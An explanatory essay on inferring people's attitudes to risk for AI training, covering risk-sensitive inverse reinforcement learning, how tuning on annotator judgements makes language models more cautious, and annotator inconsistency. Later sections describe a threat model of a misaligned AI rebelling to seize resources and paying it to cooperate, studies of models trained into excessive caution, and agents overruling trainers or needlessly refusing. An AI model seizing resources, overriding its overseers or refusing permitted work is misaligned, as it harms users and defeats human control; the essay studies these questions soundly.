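### Inferring an attitude to risk

An agent that copied these participants would stop at yellow lights and build stable towers whatever the odds. An agent that instead inferred their attitude to risk separately from their goals could predict what they would do when the odds changed, and its designers could decide whether it should share that attitude.

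Singh and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that people are risk-neutral. Their method, risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, estimates both a person's reward and how she turns a range of possible outcomes into a single score.

One such score is the tail average, or conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst α of cases. On the short route, one run in a hundred ends in a fall and earns −112, while the others earn −12. The worst 5% of runs therefore contain one fall and four ordinary runs:

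(−112 + 4 × −12) / 5 = −32

For any α of at least 1%, the tail average of the short route is −12 − 1/α. The detour always earns −15, so its tail average is higher whenever α is less than one third.

| Runs that count | Short route | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −13 | −15 |
| Worst half | −14 | −15 |
| Worst third | −15 | −15 |
| Worst quarter | −16 | −15 |
| Worst 5% | −32 | −15 |
| Worst 1% | −112 | −15 |

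A trainer who judges by the worst quarter of runs values the short route at −16, the same value as a trainer who thinks a fall has a 4% chance. The average over the worst quarter is one of a family of scores called coherent risk measures, each of which provably equals an ordinary average taken with the worst probabilities from some set. For the worst quarter, the set includes probabilities up to four times the true ones. Under these measures, disliking bad outcomes is mathematically equivalent to overestimating how likely they are.

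A set of probabilities can also represent a person who doesn't know the odds. In a classic experiment, people choose an urn and win money if they draw a red ball from it. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn, and they still choose it when black wins instead. No single guess about the second urn's mix explains both choices, but a person who assumes the worst mix each time would choose the first urn both times.

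To test their method, Singh and colleagues asked ten people to follow a car in a driving simulator as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly carried on, sped up or braked, each with a 30% chance, or changed lanes, with a 10% chance. The drivers knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide data for fitting the model and another minute to provide data for testing it.

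One driver stayed about six car lengths behind on average. The fitted model represented this driver as planning for a chance of braking between about 50% and 85%, when the true chance was 30%. Its error in predicting the distance between the cars was about 22% smaller than the risk-neutral model's. Another driver followed at about three car lengths, and the fitted model showed no clear bias. It reduced the prediction error by only 2.6% for this driver, since a risk-neutral model already fitted well.

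Singh and colleagues argue that the cautious driver did not simply care more about collisions, because both models estimated similar costs for this driver, yet the risk-sensitive one predicted much better. For a second cautious driver, though, the models' cost estimates differed. The researchers also chose the six cost terms by hand, and a steeper penalty for getting close might have explained some of the same behaviour.

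A minute of driving can also leave the estimate very imprecise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in an earlier version of the driving game, one participant's estimated set contained almost every possible combination of chances. Many of the recorded moments repeated information the model already had. Their method picks the situation whose result is likely to differ most from earlier ones, and it narrowed the estimates faster in their experiments.

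### What one set of demonstrations can't separate

Short-sightedness can also lead a trainer to avoid a cliff. Suppose she knows the true 1% risk and has no special dislike of falls, but each step into the future matters 20% less to her than the one before (γ = 0.8). The danger is spread evenly along the short route, but the three steps it saves come at the end.

Expected penalty for a fall: (1/12) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹) ≈ 0.39

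Three steps saved: 0.8¹² + 0.8¹³ + 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.17

She takes the detour because the danger is near and the saving is far away. An agent that assumed she planned ahead would infer that she was afraid of falling.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when nobody knows how far ahead a person plans. With one widely used method, if the designer assumes the wrong discount factor γ, either no reward explains the behaviour or exactly one does, and that one may be wrong. The second case is more dangerous because nothing warns the designer. More encouragingly, when more than two people had the same goal but different horizons, usually only a few combinations of γ values could explain everyone's behaviour.

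A person's choices reveal little about the reasons behind them. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy on a grid with S squares and A moves provides S × (A − 1) known numbers, while the person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about where each move leads add up to 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknown ones. With ten squares and two moves, that makes 10 known numbers and 211 unknown ones. Inferring the unknown numbers requires extra assumptions, for example that the reward is already known.

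In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make that assumption and ask whether a person's behaviour then reveals her attitude to risk. They represent this attitude as a utility function, a curve that converts the total reward of a run into its value to her. The curve is a straight line if she is risk-neutral and flattens out if she is risk-averse.

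Even when the reward is known, watching a trainer in one environment isn't enough to identify her curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two curves can explain the same behaviour equally well but have no best policy in common once the chances or the rewards change. An agent that picked the wrong curve could therefore imitate its trainer perfectly on one hillside and choose a route she would never take on the next. Seeing her best choices in every possible environment would identify the curve exactly. No real observer will see that many, but each new environment can rule out some of the candidates.

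The table illustrates this with the cliff example, showing how many extra steps each of three trainers would walk to avoid different chances of a fall.

| Chance of a fall | Weights losses with exponent 0.69 | Judges by the worst quarter of runs | Thinks a fall costs 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 100 | 200 |

At a 1% risk, they are indistinguishable. A path with a 10% risk singles out the first trainer, and one with a 50% risk separates the other two. Identifying the short-sighted trainer requires a different test. If all the danger lay in the last step of the short route, she would discount its penalty to about 0.09, less than the 0.17 she saves by taking that route, so she would take it.

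This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that watching a person in more environments can't reveal what she wants, because the assumptions differ. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward is known and that the person follows her attitude to risk without mistakes, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any reward and any kind of irrationality. The table, too, works only because it limits the trainers to three types.

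Real people may not have one fixed attitude to risk either. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with money rewards. Ten made different choices depending on how much they had already earned. Someone with €1,000 might gamble for another €150, but take a sure €50 if she had nothing. Her attitude to risk would seem inconsistent to an agent that ignored how much money she had.

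### Asking better questions

Designers can also ask people to choose between gambles with stated odds, which removes any doubt about what odds people believe they face. Cheng and colleagues' method assumes that every answer matches the person's true attitude. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for answers that don't, for instance because the person is tired or finds the options almost equally good.

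Their method starts with a list of possible attitudes, all equally likely, and updates the list after each answer. Suppose the list has a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive driver, who would choose a certain safe option 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. If the person chooses it, the probability that she is the conservative type rises from 33% to 53%:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.53

The method then picks its next question based on her answers so far. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate converges on her true attitude exponentially fast as the number of questions grows, provided that attitude is on the list. Her answers describe how she treats odds she has been told, so they wouldn't show that she had misjudged the risk on a real cliff.

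Other hidden facts can distort the estimate. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) examines people who have a fallback that the observer can't see. The fallback softens bad results, so they take more risks than they would without it, and their choices give only a lower limit on their true risk aversion. A trainer with a spare robot might let the first one walk along the cliff, and an agent with no information about the spare would infer that she hardly minded falls.

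Caution can also be mistaken for a habit of repeating previous choices. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan used the tail average to reanalyse people's choices in a well-known learning task. They found considerable risk aversion that earlier analyses had treated as such a habit.

### Correct the caution or copy it?

An agent with a good estimate of its trainer's attitude to risk could remove that attitude and pursue what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that takes a step in this direction by estimating people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. An agent that did the same for risk would learn from the driver at the yellow light that she wants to save money. It would accelerate at the 5% light because that saves more on average.

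Correction is appealing when the person would agree that she had made a mistake, but it goes wrong if the "bias" was knowledge. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the true chance of a fall is 1% or the trainer's 4%, and let q be the probability that she is right. If the agent copies her and takes the detour, it earns −15 either way. If it overrules her, it earns −13 when she is wrong and −16 when she is right:

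Average after overruling her: −13 − 3q

This is better than −15 as long as q is below two thirds. A risk-neutral agent should therefore overrule a trainer it thinks is equally likely to be right or wrong. That is reasonable if a penalty of 100 reflects how bad a fall really is. If a fall is worse than anyone told the agent, the same calculation leads it to ignore the trainer, the only person who knew how bad a fall would be.

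Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally that if an agent makes no assumptions about how a person's wants lead to her actions, then whatever the agent does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. The problem also affects ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that people's comparisons can train useful policies while only partly identifying the reward behind them, so a high score on a reward model does not prove that people are better off.

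The other option is to deliberately keep the human attitude to risk. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, argue that standard agents handle risk poorly because they neglect rare disasters and treat losses and gains alike. People handle risk imperfectly, but they do take unlikely but serious events into account, which could prevent a catastrophe in an unfamiliar setting.

*Deep CPT-RL* trains agents to maximise the prospect-theory value of a whole run instead of its expected reward. It tests this method on a simulated robot that has to find its way through a crowd and can trade safety for speed. The paper reports that, with suitable settings, the robot had fewer bad outcomes than one trained on expected reward, and its best outcomes were only slightly worse.

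No person trained this robot; its designers wrote a human-like attitude toward risk into its objective. The experiment therefore shows how such an attitude affects an agent, but not whether an agent would learn it from feedback. The result also depends on the settings. *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* applies the same theory to groups of interacting agents and can make them anything from risk-seeking to loss-averse.

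The case for copying trainers' risk aversion is strongest when the reward understates how bad a disaster would be, or when the agent has seen too few disasters to learn how likely they are. Overestimating small chances then offsets the error. If the reward and the agent's estimates are already right, overestimating only makes the agent perform worse on average, as it does on the cliff.

An agent that copies people faithfully also copies their tendency to overvalue long shots. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for gains, a 1% chance of winning counts as about 5.5%. Ignoring the curve in felt value, the agent would give up 5 points for a 1% chance of 100, which is worth 1 point on average. Designers who want the agent to copy only people's attention to disasters could use a tail average, which gives extra weight to bad results and none to lucky ones.

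Whether an agent should copy its trainer's caution also depends on what the agent is for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes between an agent that represents its user, and should share her attitude to risk, and one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers should set or limit its attitude. One of the paper's examples is a diner who prefers a guaranteed table at a mediocre restaurant to a 50% chance of one at a restaurant she likes more than twice as much. She has the odds right and the choice affects mainly her own evening, so an assistant that overruled her to raise the average quality of her dinners would serve her badly. A driver at a yellow light puts other people at risk, which gives developers a stronger reason to set limits.

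Clatterbuck and colleagues also conclude that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their real ones. Nobody in the yellow-light study was driving or stood to lose $500, so a car designed to match the risk aversion in their answers might be more cautious than the same people are on the road.

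## Language models tuned on human judgements of help and harm

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge amount of human writing. It reproduces harmful patterns as readily as useful ones, so developers then tune it using annotators' judgements of its answers. These trainers have to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example when a user asks about mixing medicines or investing her savings.

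### How a mild preference becomes a habit

In the simplest version of this tuning, which Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, annotators rank several answers by a criterion such as harmlessness. Developers combine the rankings, perhaps by majority vote, and use them to train a reward model. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

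Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into shares. One answer explains how to start, and the other only advises her to see a financial adviser. If 73% of annotators prefer the second, more cautious answer, the Bradley–Terry model from the opening section gives it a score 1 point higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the weight of this penalty, w, determines how much that point matters. If training finds the best balance between the two:

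New odds of the cautious answer = old odds × exp(1 / w)

Here w does the same job as ω in the lander experiments. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, tuning would change its behaviour as follows:

| Weight of the penalty | Share of cautious answers after tuning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the model gives the cautious answer as often as annotators preferred it. With a weight of 0.1, it gives the cautious answer almost every time, even though more than a quarter of annotators preferred the other one. A tuned model can therefore favour caution far more consistently than its annotators do, even if none of them is unusually timid.

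### A language model that stopped betting

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested whether tuning changes a language model's willingness to take risks. Their main experiment used Mistral 7B, a small model with few built-in ethical constraints. They tuned one copy for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for all three. The training material totalled only 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. When a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a polite refusal.

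The researchers then asked each copy several standard questions about risk 100 times. They asked it to describe its attitude to risk, rate its willingness to take risks, choose how much of $10 to bet on a gamble, and divide money between a share index and government bonds.

| Test | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers calling itself risk-averse, out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
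| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Average bet from $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Money in shares, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Every tuned copy was risk-averse by its own description, but only the copy tuned for all three qualities was clearly more cautious on every test. The helpful copy's self-rated willingness to take risks was higher than the original's, and both the helpful and honest copies invested more in shares.

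The self-descriptions also depended on the starting model. In the study's 2024 version, which used a different release of Mistral, 98% of the answers from the copy tuned for all three qualities described it as risk-averse. Most answers from the harmless and helpful copies described them as risk-neutral.

The bet is hard to interpret because the question is ambiguous. It offers a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". The average result for each dollar depends on whether the winnings include the original stake:

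Winnings on top of the stake: (0.33 × 2.5) − 0.67 = +$0.155

Winnings including the stake: (0.33 × 2.5) − 1 = −$0.175

A risk-neutral model should bet all $10 under the first reading and nothing under the second. A model that bets very little may be risk-averse, or it may have interpreted the question the second way.

Ouyang and colleagues also told each copy to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it answered. The copy tuned for all three qualities bet nothing whichever instruction it received, while the original bet $8.76 when told to be risk-loving. The researchers conclude that tuning creates a lasting caution that instructions can't easily override.

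Another of their tests suggests a simpler explanation for some of this. Each copy chose among six gambles, labelled A to F from safest to riskiest. The honest copy and the copy tuned for all three qualities chose B every time, whatever attitude to risk they were told to adopt. Copies with a strong dislike of risk would probably have chosen A, a guaranteed payment, at least when told to be risk-averse. These two may have picked up a habit of answering B, which the researchers could check by shuffling the labels. The harmless copy followed the instructions, always choosing A when told to be risk-averse and usually choosing one of the riskiest gambles when told to be risk-loving.

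### What the tuning may have taught

The researchers repeated the tuning on four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across all five, they estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They regard this as evidence that ethical tuning causes risk aversion.

The study can't show that the models took on their annotators' risk aversion, because the models learned directly from written examples, with no annotators comparing their answers and no reward model. Whoever wrote those examples could have been comfortable with financial risk and still thought it wrong to explain how to make bombs. The experiment therefore tests how training material affects a model's caution, but not how a person's risk aversion affects the training material.

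Even the link the study does test has other possible explanations. The researchers point out that some of the harmlessness examples contain the word "risk" but the helpfulness and honesty examples do not, so the word itself probably didn't cause the shift. But all three sets could share a careful tone, and a model that learned to write like a careful assistant might describe itself as a careful investor.

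Tuning may also have damaged the model. After Mistral was tuned for all three qualities, its score fell from 70% to 17% on a sentiment recognition test and from 33% to 10% on riddles. Its score on an intelligence test barely changed, so the damage wasn't general. Still, a model that has become much worse at recognising sentiment may have trouble with an investment question for reasons unrelated to risk.

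The comparison between models has a similar weakness. It covers only five models, and those that started with low ethics scores had the most room to change. GPT-4o started with high scores and barely changed in either ethics or attitude to risk, while Mistral changed a lot in both. Any side effect that grows with the amount a model has to change would produce the same pattern.

To test directly whether cautious annotators produce cautious models, researchers could measure each annotator's attitude to risk, then have all of them compare the same pairs of answers. They could train one reward model on the comparisons of the more cautious half and another on those of the bolder half, and use each to tune a copy of the same language model. If the first copy turned out more cautious, the difference would probably come from the annotators. Grouping the annotators by distress instead would test Kopteva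 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about shared shifts in ratings.

The figures are also dated, because the models are from early 2025 or before. Ouyang and colleagues argue that their method will outlast these models, since each of the 50 they surveyed had a stable "risk persona". Some of their results fit poorly with that claim of stability. Zephyr-7B described itself as risk-averse in 99% of its answers, yet its rating of its own willingness to take risks was the highest of any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet an average of $9.56 of its $10 but tended to choose B or C from the list of six gambles.

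Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that it is unclear how well language models' decisions match human standards of economic rationality. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that it is unclear whether the models combine lasting preferences with adjustment to circumstances in anything like the way people do.

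### A forecast is not a bet

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, Mistral's average "investment score" fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after tuning. The score is based on the model's answers about companies' spending plans, not on investments of its own. The researchers gave each copy of the model transcripts in which large American companies discussed their results with investors, and asked how each company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1, "decrease substantially" scored −1, and both "no change" and "no information" scored 0.

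The copy tuned for all three qualities gave at least half of the 9,348 transcripts a score of exactly 0. It mostly stopped predicting changes in either direction, whereas a pessimistic forecaster would have predicted cuts. Reporting a company's plans correctly also doesn't require an appetite for risk, because the plans are facts about the company. The researchers had cut each transcript into pieces, many of which may not have mentioned capital spending, so "no information" could often have been the right answer.

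GPT-4o gives another reason to doubt that risk aversion caused the fall. Its answers to the questions about risk hardly changed after tuning, but its investment scores also fell to nearly zero in a smaller test with 500 transcripts. Something other than its attitude to risk must have changed how it read the transcripts.

Lower scores weren't always worse. The researchers checked how well each copy's scores predicted what companies spent two quarters later. To compare copies fairly, one can multiply each copy's estimated effect by the typical spread of its scores:

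Original: 0.0607 × 0.119 ≈ 0.007

Harmless: 0.4518 × 0.045 ≈ 0.020

Helpful: 0.4031 × 0.051 ≈ 0.021

All three: 0.2969 × 0.014 ≈ 0.004

The harmless and helpful copies predicted smaller increases than the original, but their scores were almost three times as closely tied to later spending. The result for the copy tuned for all three was not statistically significant. All the improvements were small compared with what was already clear from the companies' finances. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that light tuning can improve forecasts, while too much could lead companies to underinvest. A company relying on the most heavily tuned copy would get very little information, and whether it underinvested would depend on how much it would invest without a forecast.

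These tests also can't measure how often a tuned model needlessly refuses a request, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, or how often a model working as an agent stops to ask for permission it doesn't need. A model could turn down every gamble and still answer the question about cleaning products. Developers worried about either kind of over-caution have to measure it on the model's real tasks.

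### Whether annotators hold the views they report

A language model can learn an annotator's caution even if she has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. One annotator saw an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, and on three occasions rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

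In the other dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to essentially the same request in more technical language. Of 281 pairs of ratings for requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who construct an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no opinion and 32% an opinion constructed on the spot. A reward model trained on either kind of answer may learn to react to alarming words instead of dangerous requests.

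The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. This suggests that the inconsistent annotators were the less cautious ones. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the average harm rating rose and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. Since the average rose, most of these verdicts probably changed from harmless to harmful.

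A hypothetical request shows how this can happen. Suppose any rating above 50 counts as a vote for "harmful", and five people rate the request:

Consistent annotators: 65, 60

Inconsistent annotators: 45, 40, 30

The five annotators vote "harmless" by three to two, but removing the inconsistent annotators changes the verdict to "harmful" by two to none. A model trained on the second verdict would be more likely to refuse the request, so filtering the data this way would probably make a model more cautious. Developers couldn't assume that they had removed only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

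The result suggests that much of the caution in these ratings is consistent, but it may still be misplaced. The trainer who always treats a 1% chance of a fall as 4% is consistent but overstates the risk. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale. An annotator who rates every request between 90 and 100 can never give two ratings more than 10 points apart, however little attention she pays. In a dataset with many alarming requests, she would look both cautious and reliable. Adding some plainly harmless requests would help distinguish careful annotators from those who rate everything as dangerous.

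The researchers also tried to use annotators' demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour to predict who would be inconsistent. These factors explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers can't solve the problem by hiring a different kind of person. They could let annotators answer "I don't know", an option that Ghafouri and colleagues note can change survey results dramatically. They could also repeat a few questions to see which views stay the same.

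### Whose caution should count

Most annotators might mark down an answer that tells an adult the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Whether developers should keep such caution depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne describes three possible roles, which developers rarely distinguish.

In the first role, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. A good annotator gives the verdict the designers would have given. If annotators reject an answer that the designers consider acceptable, the annotators have made a mistake, and the designers are free to overrule them. Designers can look for such mistakes by comparing annotators' verdicts with their own on a set of answers. On this view, annotators' caution should affect the model only where the designers share it.

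In the second role, annotators provide evidence. Pharmacists can judge better than randomly chosen people whether information about doses leads to poisonings, and good poisoning statistics may be better evidence than either group's judgement. A representative group is more useful than a group of experts for finding out what the community considers acceptable. Disagreement within that group is part of the answer, so Coyne recommends that developers record the share of people who objected as well as the majority verdict.

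In the third role, annotators have some authority to decide what the model may do. Their judgements count because of whom they represent, even if they can't show that an answer would harm anyone. Similarly, drivers should obey a town's speed limit even if it is lower than the town's engineers recommended. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also developers who have agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

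One objection is that annotators can't have authority over the people who hire them and write their instructions. Coyne replies that organisations often create bodies that have power over them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Developers could choose the questions and the voting rule, then accept the verdicts.

In the cliff example, once someone has counted the falls and found a 1% risk, the weight given to the trainer who believes the risk is 4% depends on her role. If she serves as a source of evidence, she has nothing more to contribute. If she belongs to a representative group with authority, she would keep her vote. If she serves as an extension of the designers, they would overrule her unless they had also misjudged the risk.

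Whether filtering is justified also depends on the role. Designers can drop inconsistent annotators from the first role without wronging anyone, and from the second if inconsistency is a sign of poor judgement. In the third, dropping them is more like removing voters from the register, and in Ghafouri and colleagues' data it would have changed the result for almost one request in five. But someone who answers at random because she has no opinion isn't really voting. Asking her again, or letting her abstain, would respect her authority better than counting a random answer or excluding her.

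The wording of the instructions can push annotators into different roles. In Coyne's example, asking which answer best fits company policy invites annotators to think like the designers. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive treats their judgements as evidence about the community. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all gives them a decision to make. An annotator might object to the painkiller answer under one question and accept it under another.

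Coyne recommends dividing the annotators' task into parts and choosing a role for each. For the painkiller answer, experts could judge whether the dose is correct, and a representative group could decide how much risk of misuse is acceptable. A single "harmfulness" rating mixes these judgements, so developers can't tell whether a low mark came from a factual error, which they should correct, or from a value judgement that they may have promised to respect.

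### Caution that designers choose

Designers can also decide how cautious a model should be without consulting annotators. In *Risk-averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a reason to do so. They worry about a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers never intended) that could either cooperate with people or rebel to try to seize far more resources. If the AI is risk-neutral, even a small chance of an enormous gain makes rebellion attractive, and people can't afford to pay it enough to cooperate instead. If it is sufficiently risk-averse about resources, a modest but reliable payment could be enough to secure its cooperation.

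Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether they could train language models to have such an attitude. Thornley also worked on this study. The researchers used constant absolute risk aversion, which has a single setting, α. An AI with this attitude considers a gamble with uncertain payoff X just as good as a guaranteed payment of:

−(1 / α) × ln E[exp(−α × X)]

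They set α to 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is then worth:

−100 × ln(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ $38

The AI should therefore take the coin flip over a guaranteed $37 but turn it down for a guaranteed $39. Unlike a person who inflates small chances, it uses the correct probabilities. Its caution comes from placing less and less value on each extra dollar, and the effect grows quickly with the stakes:

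| Prize in a coin flip | Average payoff | Worth to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $69 |

The same formula gives the payment needed for an AI to cooperate rather than rebel. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability p and wins the AI a vast fortune, while failure costs it nothing. The AI should accept any guaranteed payment above −100 × ln(1 − p) dollars, which is about $11 if rebellion has a 10% chance of success, $69 at 50% and $461 at 99%. A risk-neutral AI with a 10% chance of gaining $1 billion would want at least $100 million.

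The payment needed to keep a risk-averse AI from rebelling depends on the AI's chance of success and hardly at all on the size of the fortune it could win. The payment has to keep rising as that chance approaches certainty, and the proposal fails if the AI is sure to win, because rebelling is then no longer a risk.

This much caution would be a serious handicap elsewhere. With the same setting, an AI would pay about $91 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $500, an average loss of only $5. The designers therefore wanted the AI to be this cautious with its own resources and to follow its users' preferences when handling their resources.

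### One model that learned too much caution

Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of what they call a constitution, a short list of first-person statements about the model's character. One copy of each model had the constitution in its instructions and acted as a teacher. A second copy had no constitution and learned to answer as the teacher would in 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity grants. None of the situations was a simple menu of two gambles with numerical odds, so the models could not just learn the format of the main test.

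The researchers compared this method with training directly on gambles like those in the test, using two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. The character-trained models were competitive on the test. The researchers then changed the format, for example by describing the odds in words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. In the new formats, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on gambles. With the Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training.

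A further test checked whether the models had learned the right amount of caution, using gambles close to the point where the AI should be indifferent. The larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every item, even though every version of the constitution told the model to accept clearly worthwhile risks and one included the words "I am risk-averse, not timid". It answered without doing the calculation, so it seems to have learned that it should avoid risk but not how much risk to accept.

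More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Adding worked examples usually made the models less likely to choose as intended, even though half the examples favoured the gamble. Describing the model's character worked better than giving it procedures. The Gemma models needed extensive training before they changed much.

The researchers could recognise the Gemma model's over-caution because they had chosen a target. Nobody had set one for the Mistral copy that put 3.49 out of 10 into shares, so we can't tell from its score alone whether it had become too cautious or had previously been too bold. A numerical target lets others check whether the model meets it and argue about whether the target should be different, though it doesn't make the designers' choice right.

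The training also had an unintended effect: it made the Gemma models somewhat more cautious with a user's money and in choices about saving lives, though less so than with their own resources. This matters because an assistant that valued a user's coin flip for $1 million at only $69 would give terrible financial advice.

All four models also became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In the cliff example, short-sightedness alone made a trainer take the detour. A model with both traits might avoid the short route for either reason, so reducing only its risk aversion might not change its choice.
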